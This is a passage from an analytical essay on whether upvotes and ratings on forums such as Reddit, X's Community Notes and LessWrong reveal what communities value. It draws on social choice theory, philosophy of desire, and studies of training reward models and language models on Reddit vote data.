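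The difference was smaller for upvotes, which are anonymous. Participants would probably upvote 83.0% of the views they thought were popular and 65.4% of those they thought were not. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. If 40 of a forum's 100 members held a minority view and knew it, the raw figures imply that they would write just over a quarter of the comments on the issue but cast 34% of the upvotes. By this measure, votes represent the minority better than comments do. However, members can only upvote a comment that somebody has posted, and the survey did not ask about downvotes.

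Zhao and colleagues also classified 74.4% of the links on r/politics as liberal, while 58.6% of the active members they surveyed called themselves liberal. Self-silencing might explain part of this gap, but r/politics accepts links only from approved news organisations, so the choice of sources might explain some of it too.

### Organised voting

A small group that coordinates its votes can easily outweigh members who vote casually. Nine more downvotes would have taken the bicycle-lock reply from 8 to -1, and an outside researcher couldn't tell whether they came from nine offended members, nine strangers following a link, or one person with nine automated accounts.

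Organised voting is easier to see when the organisers recruit in public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. Raters had already judged the note helpful, and it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. Journalism researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and a second one.

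Even one account can matter when a decision is close. In Laprevotte's tests (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026), a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current rules. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's defences include looking for groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for further ratings before settling the status of a provisionally helpful note.

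### How far members agree

Which members vote matters mainly when members want different things. *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) reports a survey of 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits they belonged to. The survey covered nine values: quality, variety, diversity, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy and safety. Respondents rated the current state of their subreddit on each value, said whether they wanted more or less of it, and ranked the nine values by importance.

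Members of the same subreddit disagreed a great deal. On average, they ranked safety 1.97 places away from the subreddit's mean and each of the other values 1.74 places away. Ranking the nine values at random would have produced a distance of about 2.2 places, so a subreddit's average ranking reveals fairly little about an individual member's. Ranking probably exaggerates the disagreement, because people who consider two values equally important still have to rank one above the other. The evidence also comes mostly from large communities. Weld and colleagues excluded subreddits with fewer than 15 responses when measuring agreement, and only 122 had responses from at least ten people.

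Members disagreed most about how safe their subreddit currently is, 47.4% more than they did on average about the other values. Weld and colleagues suspect that members who have experienced harassment see their community differently from the rest. If there are few such members, they will barely affect an average or a vote total, even though they know the most about the problem.

Compared with other members, moderators considered their subreddits less democratic, ranked democracy as less important, and put more weight on safety and engagement. Both groups wanted somewhat more democracy, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. On a scale where -1 means less democracy and +1 means more, moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35. Weld and colleagues report this difference as moderators wanting their communities to be "56.7% less democratic", which could be misread as wanting less democracy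 than they have now. Users with little karma considered inclusion less important than popular users did, so the people whose posts win votes may not share other members' priorities.

Weld and colleagues also tried to predict the survey results from 14 easily measured features, such as a subreddit's age, size and topic. For each value, their model tried to distinguish subreddits in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. Its average ROC AUC was 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. It was very good at predicting members' perceptions of their subreddit's size (0.936) but no better than chance at predicting how important they considered safety or how safe they currently found their subreddit.

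The 0.667 figure is modest, especially since the test left out the middle half of subreddits, which are the hardest to classify. But the survey results were noisy, because a subreddit needed only three responses to be included. The features described whole subreddits rather than which behaviours earn votes, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well votes could reveal values.

### Two ways to score +20

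Even if every member votes, a total can mislead. Suppose 100 members vote on a sarcastic comment. Sixty mildly approve (+1 on Jackson's scale) and forty strongly disapprove (-4). The net score is 60 − 40 = +20, but the mean feeling is

(60 × 1 − 40 × 4) / 100 = −1.0

The votes suggest that the group approves of the comment, while Jackson's questionnaire would show that the group disapproves. An upvote or downvote records whether the voter approves or disapproves, but not how strongly.

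Averaging feelings assumes that one person's -4 is as strong as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If the sixty mild supporters knew the forum would average the ratings, they could all claim to feel +4, which would raise the mean to +0.8.

A total also hides how divided the voters are. A comment with 20 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of +20, and so does one with 520 upvotes and 500 downvotes. In Jackson's terms, crystallisation is high for the first comment, whose voters all agree, and very low for the second, whose voters are split almost evenly. Reddit's percentage of positive votes would distinguish them, at 100% and 51%, but net scores alone would not.

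### Choosing a rule

Social choice theory studies rules for turning individual preferences into a group decision. The case for majority voting is strong when there are only two options. In 1952, Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds to a change of vote in the right direction. No rule has as strong a case when there are three or more options. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. One is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how members rank those two.

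Choosing a rule therefore partly means choosing whose wishes should prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this argument about machine learning, where any procedure that trains a model on many people's preferences applies some collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one deliberately.

An example is the reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people prefer and then guides the training of another model. It usually gives each response a score u, chosen so that the chance of a person preferring a to b is as close as possible to

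e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The people who make the comparisons differ in taste, but the model is trained without a record of who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a model trained on pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is compared equally often.

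Suppose the members of a forum rank three replies from best to worst. Sixty percent rank them blunt, gentle, rambling, and the other 40% rank them gentle, rambling, blunt.

| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to rambling | Borda count | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

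A majority prefers the blunt reply to each of the others, but the gentle reply has the highest Borda count and the highest score because everyone prefers it to the rambling reply. Without the rambling reply, the blunt one would win by 60% to 40%. The ranking of the two good replies therefore depends on whether a bad one is in the data, which violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

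Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer the rambling reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's Borda count would fall to 40%, and the blunt reply would win.

The gentle reply may still be the right choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of members like the blunt reply least. But comparisons don't directly measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, while the poorer students badly need the information. Training on pooled comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grant less, even if mentioning it does more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

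### Agreement across groups

Community Notes uses a different kind of rule. X publishes a note only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Nobody has to declare a point of view, because the system infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, introduced the model, which predicts each rating as

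rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings are 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The baseline is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so their product raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Quality is the approval left over after the model accounts for leniency and shared viewpoint. The model takes only the ratings as input and estimates all the other terms by fitting them to those ratings.

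Suppose the same 100 people rate two notes. Seventy raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and thirty belong to the other, with a viewpoint of -1. Baseline and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater.

| | Helpful ratings in the large camp (70) | Helpful ratings in the small camp (30) | Net score | Quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 70 | 0 | +40 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
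| Shared note | 49 | 21 | +40 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model can separate these notes, which a total can't do. For the partisan note, it predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the large camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the small one, which matches the ratings. The 0.5 is the part of the large camp's enthusiasm that the model attributes to shared viewpoint. X requires a quality of at least 0.40, so only the shared note qualifies.

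This rule prevents a large camp from getting its favourite notes published without support from outside it. It also reduces the influence of people who rate everything as helpful. But it isn't neutral, because in the example each camp has the same influence on a note's quality, so one member of the small camp counts for more than two members of the large one.

### Community Notes in 2026

The formula is still the core of the system, although X has added other models and checks. Since late 2025, for example, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. According to Laprevotte, a note's viewpoint must also be between -0.5 and 0.5, and its status can change for two weeks before X locks it. Contributors may now use AI to write notes, but people still rate them.

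X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte examined from November 2025 to August 2026, or about 11%. The figure is low partly because the core model pulls its estimate of every note's quality towards zero, as if the note had already received about nine ratings of zero. A note with 10 real ratings needs an average of 0.76 to qualify, after subtracting what the model attributes to the rater and to viewpoint. A note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. This protects against flukes, but some good notes are never published because too few people rate them. Laprevotte estimated that a third of the notes that failed only the quality requirement would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had.

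X also has a partial remedy for self-selected raters. It occasionally shows notes to users at random and labels the ratings they give. Of these users' helpful and unhelpful ratings on published notes, 90.8% were helpful. This suggests that published notes appeal to people beyond the contributors who sought them out. Reddit could test its scores the same way by asking randomly chosen members to vote.

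### Favouring the uncontroversial

Critics object that a rule based on agreement favours whatever nobody disputes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. People may most need reliable corrections on the topics where X publishes the smallest share of notes.

The rule may not be the only cause of this gap. People tend to write notes that suit their own camp, so notes on divisive topics may be more one-sided. And if X published corrections that half of its raters reject, it would be taking a side, which the system was meant to avoid. Still, a true note can fail only because one camp doesn't want to accept it.

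The outcome also depends on which disagreement the model measures. X's model places raters on a single line that roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on this second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model would show that raters at one end of it support the more divisive notes, but it would not by itself get those notes published, because their estimated quality stays low. The designers would still have to decide whether that support should be enough.

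A researcher who studies norms could use this kind of model to identify what a community's factions have in common. The model would give little weight to a norm that 70% of members firmly support and 30% reject, though many people would still call it the community's norm. Outside researchers can't apply the model to Reddit because they can't see how each person voted.

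## The difference between approving and valuing

Suppose all 1,200 members of the bicycle-lock forum vote on the blunt reply, react only to its bluntness, and 900 upvote it. The forum clearly approves of blunt advice. The fourth assumption concerns whether its members would stand by that approval on reflection, which more votes can't settle.

### What people mean by an upvote

People upvote a comment because they agree with it, find it funny, feel grateful for it, like its author or want others to see it. Some of these reasons have little to do with standards. A member who upvotes a bad pun may not think puns make the forum better. Another may upvote a friend's dull photograph out of loyalty, or a false claim so that more people read the corrections below it.

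Two forums have tried to separate agreement from other kinds of approval. In 2022, LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, began letting readers vote on each comment twice, once on how much they like it overall and once on whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the comment's position and its author's karma. The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, soon adopted the same system. A well-argued defence of an unpopular view can score, say, +20 overall and -15 on agreement.

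Upvote and agreement scores usually rise and fall together. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who compared them in the first year found a strong relationship, with a few exceptions, such as a comment that readers agreed with but heavily downvoted. Voters may overrate comments they agree with, or true comments may also tend to be useful. The number of readers could also produce the pattern by itself. If every comment got an upvote from 20% of its readers and an agreement vote from 10%, a comment with 100 readers would score 20 and 10, while one with 1,000 readers would score 200 and 100. Both scores would be higher for the second comment even though readers thought equally well of the two. Comparing the percentages of positive votes would avoid this problem.

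Even when agreement has its own vote, the overall score still mixes amusement, gratitude and loyalty. Some LessWrong users also doubted that people would use the agreement vote to judge whether a comment is true, and would have preferred "true" and "false" buttons.

LessWrong's annual review comes closer to measuring what readers endorse on reflection, because established users vote again on posts that are at least a year old. In the first review, which covered posts from 2018, the correlation between a post's karma and its result in the review vote was 0.36, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in results. The correlation across all posts is probably stronger, since users first had to nominate posts for the review and presumably passed over most of the unpopular ones.

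### The argument from approval to value

The argument has three premises. People approve of what they judge to be good. If they repeatedly approve of the same kind of thing, they have a stable judgement rather than a passing mood. Stable judgements that members share are the group's values.

The bad pun is a counterexample to the first premise. Collecting thousands of votes doesn't solve the problem, because it cancels out only reactions that vary, such as moods and accidents. If members laugh at cruel jokes every day, their upvotes will be as stable as any considered judgement.

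Gerard and Volkova assume a version of the second premise, that the responses a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences, even if each person behaves erratically. They compare this assumption with revealed preference theory, which provides the best defence of trusting votes.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced that theory in 1938. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys tea, an economist infers that she prefers tea. She gave up the coffee to get it, whereas she could have told a survey that she prefers coffee without giving up anything. Members of a news forum might all say they want long investigations, yet mostly upvote clips of politicians falling over. A defender of votes would say that members care about the clips and only wish they cared about the investigations. *The Language of Approval* raises the same concern about surveys of Reddit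 users and moderators, which may record aspirations that people don't act on.

This is a good reason not to take people's stated values at face value, but it supports inferring values from purchases much better than from votes. An upvote takes a fraction of a second, and upvoting a joke doesn't stop a voter from upvoting an investigation too. Paid awards are closer to purchases, and they don't follow quite the same pattern as votes. In *The Language of Approval*, broad discussion prompts did well in both votes and awards, but there were also patterns specific to paid awards. For example, posts with power-seeking language were less likely to receive Reddit gold, a paid form of recognition. The cost of an award may not be the only reason for the difference, since the people who pay may differ from the people who vote.

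Even a costly choice can conflict with a person's values. Many smokers spend a lot of money on cigarettes and wish they didn't want them.

### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

People sometimes punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, demonstrated this in an experiment with 52 students. Each student tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to one of them. Before rating the wines, the student saw ratings from four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. All four praised cup A and gave cup B, which was identical, very low marks, on average even lower than those for the vinegar wine. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the group and gave A and B the same high mark.

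One student's data were lost in a computer crash. Of the remaining 51 students, 27 rated B below A. Some of the 27 may have done so without any pressure, since 11 students rated B above A even though the wines were the same.

The students then graded the other tasters' ability. Half believed everyone would see their grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous. In public, students who had gone along with the group gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the tasters who had made the same mistake as they had. In private, they favoured the dissenter. Willer and colleagues argue that people who conform worry about seeming insincere, and that criticising a dissenter makes them look like true believers.

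A second experiment, with 76 students, used a nonsensical academic text that the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average grade of 1.56, where an A is 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who joined in the praise marked down the lone critic only when others could see the grades they gave.

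Willer and colleagues deliberately made the wine tasters anxious, for example by telling them that the group would meet for a discussion afterwards. The effect also seems to require some doubt about the right answer. In a pilot with 18 students, the students did not go along with simulated tasters who praised the vinegar wine. People can more easily doubt their judgment about whether one wine is slightly better than another, or whether a comment is slightly too harsh.

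Votes on Reddit are anonymous, like the grades in the private condition, so this objection applies less to them than to written rebukes or signed reactions. Some evidence about signed approval comes from X, which in June 2024 began letting only a post's author see who had liked it. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, examined 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They expected more likes for accounts that people might be embarrassed to support publicly, such as those of politicians, extremists and sex workers. They found no detectable increase compared with accounts of actors, singers and similar figures, or compared with reposts, which remained public. In a separate survey of 203 users, some said they would be a little more willing to like such content in private,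 but the group averages hardly changed.

Visibility may therefore distort likes less than the wine experiment suggests. But Chuai and colleagues measured the total number of likes, not whether people meant them, so two changes could have cancelled out. Some people may have started liking posts by politicians they secretly supported, while others stopped liking posts by politicians they had only pretended to support.

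### Acting on impulse

Anonymous votes can also differ from people's values because voters act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a bowl of crisps. If the host concludes that she loves crisps, he will refill the bowl, even though she may want him to take it away.

Their mathematical model splits a reader of an online feed into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability q that her reflective self still has something to gain from reading on. There is also a probability p that the item grips her impulsive self, in which case she reads the next one whether or not she still wants to. An item is worth v on average while her reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards. Reading it always costs W, the value of whatever else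 she could have done with the time. If she visits the feed at all, then on average

items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she reads while her reflective self is still interested. The second covers those she reads after the point where she would rather have stopped. The table gives the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

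| Feed | q | p | Items read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two different changes each raise her reading from five items to eight. One makes her better off and the other worse off, but a company that counts only items read can't tell which has happened. In the last row, she would read 14 items per visit and lose 4 points, so she doesn't visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

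The model is about how long people read, not how they vote. Upvoting is more deliberate than scrolling, but it can be just as quick. If a forum adds more cruel jokes and gets more upvotes, it faces the same uncertainty as the company, because its members may be enjoying themselves more or may be laughing at things they would rather not find funny.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to find out how far people's behaviour departs from what they say they want. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

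Overall, users liked the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selections were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

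Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including replying and lingering on a tweet for two minutes, so this result doesn't show that likes in particular conflict with what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at kinds of behaviour separately. They asked users in the United States about Schwartz's basic values and had a language model label the values in posts. For each user, they compared the order of the user's stated values with the order of the values that attracted each kind of response. The table shows the average correlations.

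| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | -0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values somewhat, while replies had almost no relation to them, perhaps because people often reply to object. X's algorithm tended to promote posts whose values users ranked low (a correlation of -0.15). Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could explain this, since X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The figures for responses come from only 961 responses by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

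These results make the objection from impulse less serious for upvotes than for engagement as a whole. The correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 are still modest, but errors in labelling the posts probably lowered them. Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts with the most likes across the platform matched participants' values less well than the posts participants had liked themselves. A community's vote totals may therefore be a worse guide to a member's values than her own votes.

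### Valued but seldom upvoted

People can also value things that earn few votes, as Jackson's sketches of duties suggested. A help forum, for example, depends on people who ask questions, and its members would probably say they value newcomers who do so. Yet posts full of questions tend to score badly on Reddit. Even if this penalty is real, members aren't necessarily hypocrites, because they can want a forum where everyone feels free to ask without wanting to read any particular question.

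Prices work similarly. Water is more useful than diamonds but much cheaper, because its price depends on what one more litre is worth to people who already have plenty. On a history forum that gets a hundred accurate answers a day, another one may get three upvotes while a rare joke gets thirty. Yet members would miss the accurate answers far more than the jokes if either disappeared.

### Wanting to want

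Philosophers have long argued about whether what people want can show what is worth wanting. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means good to desire, and people can desire bad things.

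Mill's defenders reply that he was talking about evidence, not offering a definition. If nobody had ever wanted happiness, it would be hard to persuade anyone that happiness is good. On this reading, a forum's upvotes can be some evidence that bluntness is worth having, but other evidence can outweigh it, such as newcomers leaving upset.

Mill also argued that since each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Henry Sidgwick replied in *The Methods of Ethics* that even if each part of the general happiness is desired by someone, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the whole. The third premise of the argument from votes has the same weakness. If each member of a repair forum upvotes only answers about her own model of bicycle, answers about every model will get many upvotes, even if no member cares whether owners of other models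 get help.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) explains how someone can act on a desire while rejecting it. Frankfurt describes a drug addict who takes the drug because he wants it, but who also wants not to act on that desire. A second addict is happy with his addiction, and a third has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

Three forum members could upvote the same cruel joke with different attitudes toward it. One thinks cruelty is part of good comedy, another is ashamed of laughing, and the third has never thought about it. Their votes are identical, but only the first member clearly endorses what she voted for.

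Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needs to explain why it should have more authority. A member whose friends look down on puns may wish, for that reason alone, that she didn't enjoy them. Her upvotes may then represent her better than that wish does. Kleinberg and colleagues face the same question because their model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

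David Lewis gave a partial answer in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. Something is a value if we would value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, that is, after imagining vividly and thoroughly what it would be like to have it. The member who looks down on puns would have to imagine a forum without any, and might find that she no longer wanted to lose her taste for them.

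By Lewis's test, the 900 upvotes for the blunt reply are weak evidence of what the community values, because the voters judged only one reply, written to somebody else. To meet the test, they would have to imagine being on a forum where every answer is blunt, including the answers to their own first, badly worded questions. Nobody can do this completely, but a researcher could bring members closer by having them read a month of blunt threads and a month of gentle ones before choosing between them.

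A group's values may be wrong even if its members hold them sincerely. For example, members of a forum for people with eating disorders might believe, after a lot of thought, that they should help one another eat less. A researcher who reported this would describe their values correctly, but her report would be no reason to encourage those values. Lewis might reply that the members would stop valuing this if they fully imagined where it leads, but their votes can't show whether they would.

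### Asking people instead

If values are what people endorse on reflection, the obvious alternative to counting votes is to ask people what they value. Charlotte Lambert and colleagues surveyed Reddit moderators in 2024. According to *The Language of Approval*, the moderators valued engaging, kind and high-quality content, and wanted better tools for rewarding it. These answers are closer to standards than upvotes are, because moderators have to say what they want for the whole community. But Weld and colleagues found that moderators' priorities differ from those of other members, and people can endorse quality in general without agreeing on which comments have it.

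Asking people for their opinions also introduces bias. Willer and colleagues chose not to ask students for their private opinions, because people who have stated a belief feel pressure to behave consistently with it.

Stated preferences can also be partisan. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but a pool of twenty may have contained few.

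Discussion gives people more chance to reflect than a questionnaire does. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) set out to write rules for chatbots with the help of groups that technology companies often overlook. They held eight online focus groups with 44 female, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants in the United States. The participants first rated several conversations between a person and a chatbot and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and the researchers turned what they said into rules.

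Bergman and colleagues argue that hearing other people's reasons helps participants understand their own preferences, which surveys and votes seldom do. But the researchers chose what people talked about, and they deliberately picked ambiguous conversations. The participants also spoke on video in front of a group, the kind of situation in which Willer's students defended ratings they didn't believe. Private ratings before and after such a discussion can help show whether people changed their minds or merely went along with the group.

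In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to measure reflection itself. They had a representative sample of Americans vote on which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. They count a value as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else that matters. For example, someone who valued blunt advice might come to value honesty that a beginner can use, after realising that the point of being blunt was to be useful. The votes form a "moral graph", in which arrows run from less wise values to wiser ones.

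The graph had only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. This suggests that participants were not answering at random, but it is weaker evidence that they recognised wisdom. They read a GPT-4 story about a person moving from one value to another and said whether the change was a gain in wisdom. The researchers designed the stories to suggest that it was. If the stories always moved toward the value GPT-4 would rate as wiser, the graph could be consistent because GPT-4's ratings were consistent. Showing other participants the same change in reverse would test this. If they also called the reversed change a gain, the story was persuading them.

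Asking many people about many things is also difficult. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a representative sample of Americans submitted more than 1,000 statements about what chatbots should do and avoid in sensitive areas such as mental health. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and the researchers used a model to predict everyone else's votes. At that scale, a survey has to predict approval that nobody expressed, as ValueScope did.

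Votes and questions together show what a community values better than either does alone. On the bicycle-lock forum, a researcher could pick a few hundred comments with very high or very low scores and show them, without their scores, to a random sample of members. She could privately ask each member whether newcomers should get replies like these, then ask again after the member had read other people's reasons. If most of those who upvoted the blunt reply answered no both times, she should report that the forum rewards bluntness but doesn't value it.

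## Training language models on community votes

Developers also use votes to train language models to write replies people will like. A wrong inference from the votes then affects everything the model writes, as well as misdescribing the community.

### From votes to pairs

The training data usually consist of pairs of replies to the same post. If the blunt reply about the bicycle lock scores 8 and a gentle one scores 3, a program labels the blunt reply "preferred". It would do the same if the scores were 800 and 3, so the label doesn't show how large the gap was.

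A reward model learns from many such pairs. Rewriting the earlier formula for its predictions shows that they depend only on the difference between its ratings of the two replies, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. If voters preferred A, training barely changes the model. If they preferred B, training changes it much more, because the model gave B only an 18% chance. Developers then train a language model to write replies that get a high r. Goyal and colleagues note in the VASTU paper that a model that predicts a community's votes can also be used to score replies for this training.

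Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but r now depends on how much training has changed the language model itself:

r = β × log(probability of the reply now / probability of the reply before)

The constant β controls how closely the model keeps to its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and training has made the blunt reply twice as likely as before and the gentle one half as likely. The difference in r is then log 4, and the formula gives the blunt reply an 80% chance of being preferred.

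Anthropic tried votes as training data early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues collected millions of pairs from Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They trained models first on these pairs and then on a much smaller set of more carefully chosen comparisons. With only 500 pairs in the second stage, the first stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones.

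The votes helped more when Askell and colleagues trained a model to label the higher-voted reply good and the other bad, rather than to rank one above the other. This discarded some of the information in the votes, but it raised accuracy on the next task by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspect that a model that has learned voters' exact ranking has to unlearn some of it when the next task ranks things differently. If so, the votes were useful mainly as a rough guide to good writing, and voters' particular tastes made the next task harder to learn.

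### The Stanford dataset and its timing rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, made Reddit votes easy for other researchers to use. It has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, including r/askculinary, r/legaladvice and r/askhistorians. Three of the subreddits, r/askengineers, r/askculinary and r/askbaking, supply 42% of the pairs. A successor, Stanford NLP's SHP-2, has between one and ten million pairs and adds data from Stack Exchange.

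The dataset includes a pair only if the preferred reply was not the earlier one, so that replies don't win through a head start. Other confounds remain, such as the author's standing and lucky early votes. Stanford's documentation acknowledges herding. It also warns that Reddit users are disproportionately male and Western, and that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one.

The rule can also create a bias. Suppose a forum likes put-downs and patient explanations equally, so each wins half the time, but put-downs are quicker to write and come first in 90 of every 100 pairs that contain one of each. The explanation wins 45 of those 90 pairs, and the rule keeps these 45. In the other 10 pairs the put-down comes second, and the rule keeps the 5 that it wins. The explanation is the preferred reply in 45 of the 50 remaining pairs, so a model would learn that the forum strongly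 prefers explanations. To detect the error, a developer would need the discarded pairs, which would show that late put-downs win as often as late explanations.

Another rule requires both replies to have at least one more upvote than downvotes. The dataset therefore compares popular replies with slightly less popular ones and contains no replies that a community rejected. It leaves out the part of Jackson's curve below indifference, which represents disapproval. Stanford advises against using the data to teach models to avoid harm, for much the same reason.

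Stanford's reward model picked the preferred reply in 72.8% of test pairs. According to the documentation, a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it is trained on cooking questions and tested on questions about cars.

### Training for a particular community

If communities want different things, a model trained on all their votes together may suit none of them well. Pooled pairs also produce a ranking by Borda count, which can put first a reply that most members wouldn't choose. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve the differences between communities by putting the subreddit's name before each question during training. They used about 1.37 million pairs from 187 subreddits, applied a timing rule like Stanford's, and required the preferred reply to have at least twice the other's score.

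The table shows how much the name helped. The first two columns give a reward model's accuracy on real pairs. For the last column, GPT-4 compared replies generated by the model trained with names and by one trained by DPO without them. The column gives how often GPT-4 picked the first model's reply when asked which would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

| Topic | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Wins for the model trained with names |
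|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% |

The subreddit's name hardly improved the predictions of real votes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name is often redundant because the question already reveals the community, and they found that it helped generated replies less when the subreddit was easier to guess. The wins are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on GPT-4's judgement of what suits each subreddit. GPT-4 also saw the subreddit's name, so it may have favoured replies that fit a stereotype of the community. Its successor, GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance at predicting real votes in Li and colleagues' test.

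Human judges preferred the model trained with names in 46.5% of comparisons and the other model in 37.1%, with the rest tied. The largest gap was in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. However, 42% of the judges were new to the subreddit they were judging and had only browsed it for five to ten minutes. Some of the advantage may also be unrelated to community norms, because at least one judge marked a reply as gibberish in 14.2% of cases for the model trained with names, compared with 18.8% for the other model.

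Telling a model which community to imitate seems to help less than training it on that community's votes. In *Modeling Community Attitude through Reaction Tone*, Wen and Ma (2026) compared online communities' real reactions to news events with simulated ones, and found that describing the community in the prompt did not by itself make the simulations more faithful.

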